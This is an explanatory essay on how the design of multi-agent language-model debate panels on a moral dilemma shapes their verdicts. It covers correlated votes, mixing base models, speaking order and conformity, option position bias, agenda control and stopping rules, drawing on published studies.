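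The average correlation can also be misleading when the correlations are unequal. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* therefore includes a second measure, which divides n by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. This eigenvalue grows when many of the votes share a common pattern. If five agents have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and a sixth is independent, the formula with the average correlation gives 1.6 voices and the eigenvalue measure gives 1.4.

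Moral questions have no answer key, so there are no errors to correlate. The official would have to correlate the agents' votes across many dilemmas instead. Repeating only the flood case could hide the leaning completely, because if the agents choose B every time, their votes don't vary and r can't be calculated. The formula also doesn't measure how many moral perspectives a panel contains. Six personas written to oppose each other might have r = −0.1 and count as twelve voices, but only because their votes tend to balance out.

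### A shared leaning or shared good reasons

Agreement isn't always a defect, because some cases are easy. Six competent people would agree that a doctor shouldn't lie to patients for fun, and their votes on many such cases would be highly correlated. A defender of the flood panel could make the same argument about B. If the case for the poorer district is strong, any competent reasoner should accept it, and the model may favour B by default because it learned from a lot of sensible moral writing.

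Some of the results fit this defence. Brockers and colleagues' agents converged near the scientific consensus on subjects such as vaccination, and closer to neutral on matters of taste. But in the fine-tuning experiments, agents converged just as easily on other views, including that climate change is a less serious problem. A defender can fairly reply that one-sided training made those models worse judges, just as propaganda can mislead a person, and that this doesn't discredit the original model's view. Still, agents on a same-model panel also agree when their shared leaning is bad, so their agreement can't serve as the evidence that their reasons are good.

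Better evidence would come from models that start with different defaults. If good reasons explain the agreement, panels run on those models should reach the same verdict after considering the same arguments, whereas each panel should end near its own model's default if the models' leanings explain it. The official could also give the stronger case to the side the model doesn't favour. Agents that follow reasons should then move away from the default at least sometimes.

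When agents converge without discussion, as with Claude Opus 5, it is harder to tell whether they agree because of values they share from the base model or because of good reasons. They didn't need each other's arguments, but each might have found the same good reasons alone.

The defence is weakest on contested cases. Madur's models disagreed on some of them, so a designer can't assume that every competent model would agree with the one behind the panel. When different models agree, they may have learned from similar text or from one another's answers, as the student models did in Liu, Xu and colleagues' experiments. Their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement within one model, but weaker than agreement between independent reasoners would be.

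## Whether mixing base models helps

If one model's leaning can affect every agent on a panel, an obvious remedy is to run the agents on different models. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) studied teams of ten agents that all ran on one small model. They suspect that giving copies of one model different prompts changes their style but leaves them prone to the same errors, though they didn't test this.

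Mixing base models could give the flood panel better answers, and researchers have tested this on questions with known answers. It could also stop one company's model from deciding the verdict. That matters more on a moral question, and accuracy scores can't measure it.

### Ways to assign models to agents

The simplest way to mix base models is to give each debater its own model for the whole debate. The official might run the consequentialist on a model from OpenAI, the Kantian on one from Anthropic and the care ethicist on one from Google.

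Another method picks a model at random, with a set probability for each, every time an agent speaks. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) call this Heter-MAD in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* They used GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, each with a probability of 0.5. The method works with any existing debate system because it doesn't change the prompts or the order of events.

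Which model speaks for which agent hardly matters on factual questions, but it matters in a moral debate because the Kantian may run on one model in round one and another in round two. With two equally likely models and three turns, an agent stays on the same model throughout only a quarter of the time. If the Kantian switches from the lottery (C) to protecting the poorer district (B), another agent may have persuaded it, or a different model may have taken over the persona. To tell which happened, the official would at least have to record which model produced each speech. Chance can also undo the mixing, since all the final votes in a panel of four come from the same model in one debate out of eight.

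Rotation keeps each agent on one model during a debate but changes the assignment between debates, so every model eventually represents every moral view. The drawback is that the official has to run several panels instead of one.

### Separating a moral view from its model

If each persona always runs on the same model, nobody can tell whether an agent's vote comes from its moral view or its model. In an invented example, the official has three personas and three models, called X, Y and Z. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each combination of persona and model votes for B.

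| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Average for the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 50 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Kantian | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Care ethicist | 90 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Average for the model | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 |

The care ethicist is 40 points more likely than the consequentialist to choose B on every model. But if the official runs the consequentialist on X, the Kantian on Y and the care ethicist on Z, each votes for B half the time, and the three moral views appear to make no difference. X's leaning towards B and Z's leaning against it cancel out the gap between the consequentialist and the care ethicist. Swapping X and Z would instead double the gap to 80 points, with the consequentialist choosing B 10% of the time and the care ethicist 90%.

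In this example, an agent's rate of voting for B is

rate = 50 + v + m

where v is the effect of the moral view and m the effect of the model. A fixed panel shows only the sum of v and m for each seat, and any number of reruns leaves them combined. Rotation separates them with three panels:

| Panel | Consequentialist | Kantian | Care ethicist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X (50%) | Y (50%) | Z (50%) |
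| 2 | Y (30%) | Z (30%) | X (90%) |
| 3 | Z (10%) | X (70%) | Y (70%) |
| Average | 30% | 50% | 70% |

In this layout, called a Latin square, each view runs on each model in exactly one panel, so the models' leanings cancel out in the bottom row. Averaging by model instead gives 70% for X, 50% for Y and 30% for Z. With 50 runs per panel, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for a rate near 50% and about 4 for an average over the three panels.

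The calculation assumes that a model's leaning adds the same amount to every persona, but a model might play a convincing care ethicist and a half-hearted consequentialist. The official can check this before any debate by having all nine combinations of persona and model vote alone. The comparison is harder to interpret once the debate starts, because the Kantian in panel 2 also hears a consequentialist and a care ethicist that run on different models from those in panel 1. Three more panels would cover all six ways of giving each persona a different model. Each combination would then appear twice, with the other two personas exchanging models.

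The original flood panel has four seats, so with three models, one model must take two. Over three runs, the official could assign the models in the order X, Y, Z, X, then Y, Z, X, Y, then Z, X, Y, Z. Every seat gets every model once and every model takes two seats once, but the first and last seats always share a model. If those seats belong to the consequentialist and the tenants' representative, their votes may be more alike than their views. Changing which two seats share a model from run to run would fix this.

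Models also differ in how readily they conform, so a fixed assignment can make one moral view seem more stubborn than another.

### Gains in accuracy depend on the comparison

Studies of mixed panels seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues report that mixing models improved all four debate methods they tried it on, across nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran panels of three agents, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and concluded that mixing usually doesn't improve performance. The table compares the two studies' average accuracies. Society of Minds and LLM Debate are two names for the same basic method, in which agents answer alone, read one another's answers, revise and vote.

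| Study | Debate method | Worst same-model panel | Mixed panel | Best same-model panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Society of Minds | 69.9% | 76.7% | 74.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Exchange-of-Thought | 66.5% | 75.7% | 73.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | ChatEval | 69.6% | 75.1% | 74.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | AgentVerse | 68.4% | 74.0% | 75.7% |
| Li and colleagues | LLM Debate, text | 63.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
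| Li and colleagues | Div-MAD, text | 45.9% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| Li and colleagues | DMAD, text | 54.1% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Li and colleagues | LLM Debate, images | 29.3% | 61.9% | 62.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Div-MAD, images | 27.3% | 49.6% | 46.0% |
| Li and colleagues | DMAD, images | 26.3% | 58.3% | 63.2% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Zhang and colleagues compared each mixed panel with the average of the two same-model panels and found gains of 2.7 to 8.2%. Li and colleagues compared theirs with the best same-model panel, which the mixed panel beat in one of six cases and tied in another. But all six of their mixed panels scored above the midpoint between the worst and best same-model panels, so they would look like successes by a standard closer to Zhang and colleagues'. The average is a fair baseline for someone who can't tell which model is better.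 Otherwise, the mixed panel should be compared with the best same-model panel.

By that stricter standard, three of the four mixed panels in Zhang and colleagues' study still scored higher on average. Their two models had different strengths. With Society of Minds, the GPT-4o-mini panel scored 75.4% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 57.3% for the Llama panel, but the Llama panel led by 10 points on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. The mixed panel did fairly well on both, but it beat the better same-model panel on only four of the nine benchmarks. Choosing the better same-model panel for each benchmark would give an average of 75.8% and reduce the mixed panel's lead from 2.4 points to 0.9.

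GPT-4o-mini on its own, told to think step by step and asked only once, averaged 77.0% over the same nine benchmarks, slightly above the best mixed panel. Same-model debate is therefore a weak baseline. Bertalanič and Fortuna also found it weak on hard mathematics and science questions. Ten agents that debated scored below ten agents that each revised their answers alone, with all three models and on both benchmarks, though the gaps for Llama 3.1 8B could be due to chance.

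### What debate adds to a mixed vote

A mixed panel might do well just because its votes come from different models, whether or not the agents read one another's arguments. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested this with small open models, which still make enough mistakes for an improvement to show. They formed 80 teams of three different models and had each team debate four kinds of questions, two in mathematics and two in general knowledge, for three rounds. For comparison, they also took three separate answers from each model in the team and counted the votes. This produced nine answers, as many as the debate did, without letting the agents read one another's.

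The debates averaged 88.4% and the votes without debate 89.4%. The difference of 1.04 points was statistically significant and was nearly the same on a second set of problems. Debate did better in 83 of 320 comparisons. It also used more computation, because the agents reread one another's answers in every round.

Pooling answers from different models helped some teams. In 19 combinations of team and task, a weak or middling team beat its best member by at least 10 points, but the vote without debate beat that member by even more. A team's accuracy depended mainly on how strong its members were. All-strong teams averaged 93.7%, all-middling teams 87.0% and all-weak teams 75.6%. When two models shared three seats, the debates averaged 83.0% if the stronger model had two seats and 79.8% if the weaker one did.

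These results answer a different question from Zhang and colleagues'. A mixed panel can beat same-model panels and still lose to a simple vote among its own models, in which case the variety of models helps but the discussion doesn't.

Discussion may work differently on mixed panels. In one result, mixed teams overturned an initially wrong majority 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for same-model teams. Some of that gap may arise because copies of one model share mistakes, so no member has a better answer to offer. On a moral question, a mixed panel might also be more likely to overturn a first-round majority for B, but there would be no answer key for checking whether the change was an improvement.

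A majority vote can also reject a good answer that came up in the debate. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates on multiple-choice science questions, at least one of ten Ministral 3 8B agents had the correct answer 81.0% of the time, but the vote chose it only 62.0% of the time. This gap overstates how much knowledge the vote discarded, since ten agents guessing among four options would include the correct one 94% of the time. Still, if adding a second model leads someone on the flood panel to argue for relocation (D), a majority vote may produce the same verdict as before.

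None of these experiments used moral questions, and most of the models were small or are now old. On a factual test, a designer can identify the stronger model and give it more seats. Nobody has a similar ranking for models' moral judgment, so the flood official can't use the finding that a team is about as good as its members to choose models.

### Models that share a leaning

Mixing base models can only cancel the leanings they don't share. If different models' votes are highly correlated, adding models raises the effective number of independent votes as little as adding agents does.

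The study of nine judges from seven model families suggests that models from different companies have a good deal in common. Madur's five models agreed on 79 of 100 moral scenarios. If they voted on those 79 without personas or discussion, any mix of them would usually return the same verdict. On the other 21, the choice of models could decide the verdict.

Li and colleagues similarly conclude from their accuracy results that differences between models don't necessarily lead to different reasoning. That is plausible, but they compared scores rather than reasoning. Two models can reach the same answer by different arguments, and in a moral debate those arguments may be the reason to include both models.

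A company's name is also a poor guide to how different two models are. Ferreira and colleagues barred teams from including two models of the same vendor and generation, but allowed a Qwen3 model to join a Qwen3.5 model. Their wider pool included R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on answers from its R1 model. A panel that paired it with another Qwen model would look mixed by company name, even though both are Qwen models.

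Choosing models by their verdicts would be better. The official could give several models a few dozen similar dilemmas, without personas, then pick capable ones whose verdicts often differ. If every candidate model favors B in the flood case, a mix of them will still favor B.

### What mixing could do for a moral panel

One way to score a moral panel is to compare its verdicts with what most people prefer, as Kim and colleagues did for single models on the Moral Machine dilemmas. If mixing moved the panel closer to the majority, the official would learn that it represents public opinion better, which would be useful for a council that wants its decision to reflect residents' views. It wouldn't show that the panel's moral judgment had improved, because a majority can be wrong and the panel may have good reason to move away from it. The standard also fails on cases that divide people evenly.

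A more modest aim of mixing models is to bring out arguments that a single model would miss. Accuracy studies provide little evidence on this, but work on open-ended writing is more relevant. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the results differ when the same debate is run again, using tasks that included writing argumentative essays. They scored sets of five results from 1, if all mean the same thing, to 5, if all are completely distinct. All the agents in a debate ran on the same model.

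| Essay-writing method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.52 | 1.71 |
| Debate without personas | 1.47 | 1.68 |
| Debate with professions as personas | 1.67 | 1.75 |
| Debate with thinking styles and selected reading | 2.24 | 1.92 |

Debate without personas made the essays slightly more alike. Personas such as an economist or a lawyer gave the agents more varied starting points, but in the tests with Qwen3-8B that variety shrank about as fast as it did without personas. The last method gave each agent a persistent way of thinking, such as analytical or emotional, and let it read only the two responses least like its own. Quality stayed about the same, according to a model acting as judge.

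Different base models might likewise start far apart and then converge. Keeping a mixed panel varied may therefore require limiting what the agents read, as well as using different models. But in a moral debate, a Kantian agent that reads only the two speeches least like its own may never see the objection its closest ally would have raised.

Ferreira and colleagues also tested personas on same-model teams, using unusual reasoning styles such as a Zen master who speaks in koans. Personas lowered accuracy, and sets of nearly identical personas lowered it most, by 7.3 points on commonsense questions. More capable models lost less accuracy. The mixed-model teams, which did slightly worse in debate than in a simple vote, had no such personas. Neither test covers a moral panel that mixes models and gives every agent a persona.

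For the flood case, mixing models may be most useful because rotating them among the views shows how much the models matter. If B wins in every rotation, the verdict doesn't depend on which of these models speaks for which view, although a leaning they all share could still explain it. If B wins only when model X speaks for the Kantian, the official should tell the council, since the majority from any one panel would hide this. The official should also run each model as a same-model panel. If the X panel always chooses B and the Z panel always chooses A, a mixed panel's verdict may mostly reflect how many seats each model has.

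## Speaking order and control of the agenda

In the flood debate, the consequentialist spoke first in the first round, so the other three agents had read the case for protecting the larger district (A) before they answered. The official had also listed A first among the options. The order of speakers and the order of options can both affect which district gets the barrier, though neither bears on which district has the better claim to it.

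### The same models in two formats

Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested how speaking order affects verdicts on moral questions. They collected 3,272 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong, and kept the 1,000 that divided human commenters most. Each agent could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or answer that it needed more information.

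The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Each agent in a debate used a different model and had no persona, so the results reflect differences between models rather than moral views. Debates ended when the agents agreed or after four rounds. The study covers more than 30,000 debates, including a second set that added open models.

Each synchronous debate paired two of the models. The table's last column gives the share of all 1,000 disputes in which each model changed its first verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's percentages for how the debates between Claude and Gemini ended add up to 103%, so the table gives approximate figures for two of them.

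| Pair | Agreed in round one | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | About half | Over a third | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini. Its first verdict blamed only the other party in 79 to 85% of disputes, compared with 51 to 56% for the other two models. Because GPT-4.1 so rarely changed its verdict, the final verdicts in its synchronous debates were much like its first ones.

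The round-robin format reversed this. When Claude spoke first and GPT second, nearly 90% of the debates ended in one round, because GPT agreed straight away. When GPT spoke first and Claude second, only 40% did. Gemini also agreed quickly, and about 90% of debates ended in one round when it spoke second, whichever model spoke first.

In the synchronous debates, Claude and GPT agreed 66.1% of the time when neither could see the other's answer. In the round-robin debates, agreement was about 24 points higher when GPT read Claude's answer before giving its own, and about 26 points lower when Claude read GPT's answer first. Claude therefore seems to have moved away from GPT's verdict more often than it followed it. The round-robin prompt also told each agent its place in the order, which may explain part of the difference.

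When all three models debated in round-robin order, they reached agreement on virtually every dispute. When Claude spoke first, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round, whichever model spoke next. When GPT spoke first and Claude spoke last, more than 70% of debates ended with a verdict blaming the other party, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. GPT also changed its verdict significantly more often when it spoke right after Claude. An agent's influence therefore depended on how early it spoke and on who spoke between it and the others.

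One of the published debates concerns a man who refuses to take his girlfriend to Disneyland in Florida, a trip she calls a dealbreaker. Gemini spoke first and blamed the girlfriend. Claude blamed neither of them, and GPT, speaking third, said it agreed with Claude. Gemini kept its verdict in round two, blamed both people in round three and joined the other two models in round four. GPT might have blamed neither person even without hearing Claude, or it might have followed Claude. Only a rerun with GPT speaking first could help tell which.

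### Inertia and conformity in numbers

Speaking order isn't quite the same as the order of documents in a prompt. As *When Order Matters* (2026) points out, changing the order of speakers also changes what the later speakers write, because each of them responds to a different history. To separate the influences on each verdict, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that gives every possible verdict v a score:

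score of v = θ + φ + αs + γ₁n₁ + γ₂n₂

- θ is the language model's general preference for v, such as GPT's tendency to blame the other party.
- φ is the effect of the dispute itself, which is the same for all the language models.
- s is 1 if the agent gave v in the previous round and 0 if it didn't, so α measures inertia.
- n₁ is the number of times agents gave v in earlier rounds, and γ₁ measures conformity to those verdicts.
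- n₂ is the number of agents that have already given v in the current round, and γ₂ measures conformity to them. In a synchronous debate, n₂ is always 0.

The probability of verdict v is exp(score of v) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all five verdicts. Adding γ₂ to a verdict's score therefore multiplies its odds by exp(γ₂), the odds ratio, which is 9.20 for GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 has a 30% chance of blaming both people, the odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. After one earlier speaker in the same round blames both, the odds become 0.3/0.7 × 9.20 = 3.94, a probability of 3.94/4.94, or about 80%. After two such speakers, the probability is 97%.

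| Model | Odds ratio for its own last verdict | For one verdict in an earlier round | For one verdict in the same round | A 30% chance after one verdict in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.9 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 18% |

These effects explain how GPT could be the most stubborn of the three main models in one format and the most compliant in the other. Suppose GPT finds two verdicts equally plausible and gave the first of them in the last round. In a synchronous debate, the odds that it repeats that verdict are 8.31 to 1, a probability of 89%, leaving aside the weaker effect of earlier rounds. If another agent has just given the second verdict in the same round, the odds fall to 8.31 to 9.20, a probability of 47%. In round one, GPT has no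 earlier verdict to offset the previous speaker's effect.

DeepSeek had about as much inertia as GPT, but it became less likely to choose a verdict that another agent had just given. Since only some models tend to follow the previous speaker, a designer can't predict the effect of speaking order without testing the models on the panel.

The exact effect sizes depend on the statistical model. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen allowed each debate to have its own leaning, GPT's 80% in the example fell to about 73%, though the ranking of the language models stayed the same. A version that let inertia and conformity affect each other fitted the data better. In that version, one speaker supporting a verdict in the same round hardly drew Claude towards it if Claude held a different one, but multiplied by about 12 the odds that Claude would keep it if it already held it. Claude's figure of 1.03 averages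 over both situations.

Conformity here means only that verdicts tend to follow earlier verdicts. Each verdict came with up to two paragraphs of reasons, so the experiment can't show whether GPT followed Claude's verdict or its argument. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran each experiment only once. The averages over 1,000 disputes are probably reliable, but the outcome of any one dispute could change in a rerun. The models didn't use extended reasoning before answering, and no debate had more than three agents or used the same model for two of them.

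A moral panel also differs in that its agents have persona prompts. An agent prompted as a Kantian, with a list of forbidden moves, may be less willing to follow a consequentialist than a GPT-4.1 agent with no assigned view would be. But the first speaker could have more influence when the prompt leaves the choice open, as it may between a lottery and the poorer district.

### Where an option stands on the list

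Language models can also favour an option because of its place on the list. *SCOPE* (2025) measured this on four-option multiple-choice questions. Older models from OpenAI and Meta chose the first option most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, describes the size of the bias as well established but its direction as disputed. A model may favour the letter A rather than the first position, and the two effects are hard to separate because most lists label the first option A.

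The best evidence on moral questions comes from *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026). Huang put 20 dilemmas to ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with four versions of each question. The versions varied in whether they asked if the model approved of a course of action or opposed it, and in whether "yes" or "no" was listed first. A model with a settled view should favour the same course in all four. Comparing the versions separates the effect of an answer's position from the effect of the words "yes" and "no".

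Claude Haiku 4.5 was 33 percentage points less likely to favour a course when the answer supporting it came first. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off, the difference was 21 points. Huang flags both models' results because some of the planned comparisons lacked readable answers. The Google models tended to favour the first answer instead, but the same model could favour the second when other labels replaced "yes" and "no". More reasoning reduced the position effect in some cases, and the maximum setting cut it from 13 points to 2 in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

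The form of the question made little difference when a model clearly preferred one course of action, and had the largest effects when the model was nearly undecided, as it may well be on the contested cases people bring to a panel.

Order can change individual answers while barely changing the average. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested one model on questions about social bias, with the options in three different orders. Using a single order misstated the model's overall rate of declining to choose by only 0.21 percentage points, but on 7.8% of the questions the model switched between answering and declining when the order changed. A researcher comparing models might safely ignore a bias that nearly cancels out across many questions, but the council has only one question, so the bias can't average out.

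### Who writes the options

The choice of options can influence the result more than their order does. Political scientists call the power to decide what a group votes on, and in what order, agenda control. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) compares online organisations, whose members vote with digital tokens, with companies. Shareholders pass proposals from management at very high rates, and management wins a disproportionate share of close votes. In the online organisations, whoever writes a proposal likewise chooses the options, their wording and their order. Management may win partly because it proposes only what it expects shareholders to accept, but choosing which proposals reach a vote is part of agenda control.

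The flood official has the same power over the panel. Temporary flood gates for both districts aren't on the list, so no agent can vote for them, however good the argument for them. Option D combines two decisions, building nothing and helping residents move, so an agent can't vote for one without the other.

Removing an option can also change the result, even if that option would have lost. In the first round, only the Kantian voted for the lottery (C). Without C, the Kantian would have had to vote for either the poorer district (B), which would have given B a three-to-one majority before the agents had exchanged any replies, or A, which would have produced a tie.

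Whoever prepares the question has to leave out some options, and can defend an omission as a substantive choice if there is a good reason for it, such as cost. An omission made for no reason is harder to spot than a biased persona prompt, because the transcript may contain no trace of the missing option.

### How the order of votes can decide the winner

Some groups vote on two options at a time and put the winner up against the next one. A debate system does the same if it has the panel drop an option after each round. When the voters have certain combinations of preferences, whoever sets the order of the votes also picks the winner.

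Take three agents from the flood panel and suppose they rank three options as follows.

| Agent | First | Second | Third | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | A (larger district) | C (lottery) | B (poorer district) | A protects 1,400 people, C protects 1,150 on average, and B protects 900 |
| Kantian | C | B | A | Equal claims come first, then the duty to those who can't protect themselves |
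| Care ethicist | B | A | C | Vulnerable people come first, and chance should not decide who gets help |

Two of the three agents prefer A to C, two prefer C to B, and two prefer B to A. Each option therefore beats one of the others and loses to one, which is called a majority cycle. The outcome depends on which option enters last:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
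| A against B | B | B against C | C |
| B against C | C | C against A | A |
| C against A | A | A against B | B |

The option considered last always wins, even though the agents' views didn't change between the rows and each vote followed majority rule. An official who favours the larger district can therefore get that result by having the panel vote on B against C first.

Cycles are uncommon with so few options. Three agents ranking three options at random would produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6% of the time. Cycles become much harder to avoid when the options can vary in several ways, such as the height of the barrier, its route and the compensation for the losing district. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that every possible policy then belongs to the same cycle, unless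 there is a stable winner. A chair who knows everyone's preferences can use this cycle to lead a majority from almost any policy to almost any other through a series of votes. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey proved a similar result under fairly weak assumptions about preferences, and found that the series could end at a policy that everyone likes less than some alternative.

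Experiments suggest that agendas also affect human groups. Levine and Plott followed *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) with *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), where they wrote that controlling the agenda alone appears to be enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, though they didn't yet know how wide a range. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) then designed an experiment that encouraged group discussion, and the agenda was still a predominant factor in the outcome. This matters for a moral panel because its designer might expect debate to correct the effect of a bad agenda. Language-model agents may behave differently from these human groups, though.

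Voters can partly defend themselves by looking ahead. Suppose the panel votes on A against B first, and the winner then faces C. The care ethicist prefers B but ranks C last and can see that B would lose to C, so it votes for A in the first round. A wins both votes. The official still controls the outcome in this example, because strategic voting produces a different winner for each of the three orders, but the winner is no longer the option that enters last.

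*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* reports that, according to a large body of theory, an agenda setter has nearly dictatorial power over sincere voters but much less over strategic ones. It argues that this underestimates the setter's power, because real committees use more kinds of agenda than the theory assumed. An agent whose persona prompt tells it to vote for what its moral theory recommends will probably vote sincerely, which makes it more vulnerable to the agenda setter's control.

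### Remedies and what they cost

If all agents give their first verdicts simultaneously, before reading any others, no agent can influence another's verdict in round one. They can then speak in turn. Under the statistical model above, a GPT-4.1 agent equally inclined toward two verdicts would side with the previous speaker 90% of the time if it had not yet chosen a verdict, but only 53% of the time if it had already chosen the other verdict.

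Keeping the whole debate synchronous removes order effects within each round, but it can give the most stubborn model more influence, as it did with GPT. It also tends to produce less agreement, and each agent has to wait a round to answer a new point.

Simultaneous answers also depend partly on the debate setup. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen asked Gemini about the same disputes outside a debate, it blamed only the other party in about 27% of them, compared with just over half in round one of a synchronous debate. Gemini hadn't yet read another agent's answer in that round, so the difference must come from the prompt, which described a debate and asked for a different answer format.

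Drawing the speaking order at random stops the official from choosing a favourable one, but the verdict of a single debate still depends on the draw. To learn how much the order matters, the official has to run the debate in several orders. A panel of four has 24 possible orders, and a panel of six has 720. At 12 model calls per debate, running all 24 orders once takes 288 calls, and each order needs repeated runs to separate its effect from chance.

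A simple rotation takes only four debates, but each agent keeps nearly the same neighbours. Since GPT's verdicts depended on whether it spoke right after Claude, neighbours can matter. The official can use these four orders instead:

| Debate | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consequentialist | Kantian | Tenants' representative | Care ethicist |
| 2 | Kantian | Care ethicist | Consequentialist | Tenants' representative |
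| 3 | Care ethicist | Tenants' representative | Kantian | Consequentialist |
| 4 | Tenants' representative | Consequentialist | Care ethicist | Kantian |

Across the four debates, every agent speaks once in each position and, within a round, once directly after each of the others. Four debates are too few to cover every sequence of three or more speakers, so they may miss an effect like the one in the three-way debates, where GPT's influence depended on whether Claude spoke second or third.

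Giving each of the four agents a different rotation of the options puts every option in each position once, without extra model calls. This spreads any position bias the agents share across the options, but doesn't remove it from individual votes. The agents would need to refer to options by name, because "A" would mean a different option to each agent.

Alternatively, agents can state their decisions in their own words and a second model can record them. Huang tried this on moral dilemmas, and two recording models agreed on 99.3% of the decisions they both scored. The method needs extra model calls and a rule for noncommittal answers, which made up about 1 to 2% of responses.

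Each agent could privately propose an option before the debate, which might put the temporary gates on the list. The official would then have to check whether the proposals are affordable and merge near-duplicates, and both tasks give the official back some control over the agenda. If all the agents run on one base model, they may also overlook the same options.

Letting one agent draft the final proposal only transfers control of the agenda to that agent. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) used such a procedure in games about dividing payoffs, where two agents could make counteroffers but only the third chose the plan that went to a vote. *Propose or Vote* (2025) studies a procedure in which members must choose between proposing and voting, so nobody votes on their own proposal. In theory, this procedure can lead to the middle member's preferred option, but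 only if the options lie along a single line, such as the height of a barrier. The result doesn't apply to the choice between two districts, a lottery and relocation, because those options can't be ordered that way.

Each agent can rank all four options on its final ballot instead of voting on them in sequence. The official can then work out the result of all six pairs from the same ballots, so no option gains from entering late. However, the panel may not return a verdict if the pairwise results form a cycle. The official then has to tell the council that every option would lose to some other option, and that a recommendation would depend on how the official broke the cycle.

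## Number of rounds, stopping rules and pressure to agree

Even with a fair speaking order, the official must still decide when the debate ends. The official set a limit of three rounds for the original flood debate, which ended at that limit with the consequentialist still holding out for the larger district (A). A different limit could have produced a different verdict, and an instruction to reach agreement could have changed the votes during the debate.

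### Common stopping rules

The simplest rule is a fixed number of rounds. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave small groups of agents six rounds to discuss moral dilemmas. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ended each debate when the agents agreed or after four rounds, and told the agents this in advance. When agents give ratings instead of choosing an option, a designer can end the debate once the ratings are close, for example within one point. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (2025) mentions systems in which agents take opposing sides and a third agent judges. A designer could let the judge end the debate once it has heard enough to decide.

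One discussion published by Keshmirian and colleagues shows how much the choice of rule can matter. In the scenario, an enemy doctor orders a parent to hand over one of two children for a fatal experiment, and will take both if the parent refuses. Two agents took turns speaking and rated how acceptable it was to choose a child, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral.

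| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |

Stopping the debate once the ratings were within one point would have ended it after round one, with both agents on the unacceptable side, while waiting for identical ratings would have ended it in round three, with both on the acceptable side. The agents' ratings were never more than a point apart within a round, so a small gap didn't show that the ratings had finished changing. Each speech mostly praised the one before it and added another reason for leniency. This is a single transcript, chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often ratings rise like this.

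### Agreement by coincidence

Stopping at the first agreement can freeze a match that would have disappeared a round later. Suppose two agents ignore each other completely. In every round, one votes to protect the poorer district (B) 70% of the time and the other does so 30% of the time, and otherwise they vote for A. The probability that they match in any one round is

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

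and the probability that they match at least once in four rounds is

1 − (1 − 0.42)⁴ = 0.89

89% of these debates end in agreement, even though neither agent has persuaded the other and they lean in opposite directions. The agreed verdict is equally likely to be A or B. If the official asked for one more round, both agents would repeat the agreed verdict only 21% of the time.

Most models don't change their answers this freely, but a small one may come closer. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran synchronous debates on everyday dilemmas between Llama 3.1 8B and three larger models. The 8B model changed its first verdict more often than any other model they tested, in up to 45% of debates. Even so, 28 to 31% of its debates ended without agreement, compared with only 8 to 15% for Llama 3.1 70B. In about a fifth of the 8B model's debates without agreement, it kept switching between verdicts. When a model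 switches that often, some of its agreements are probably coincidences too, but the debate stops once the models agree, so we can't tell whether the agreement would have lasted.

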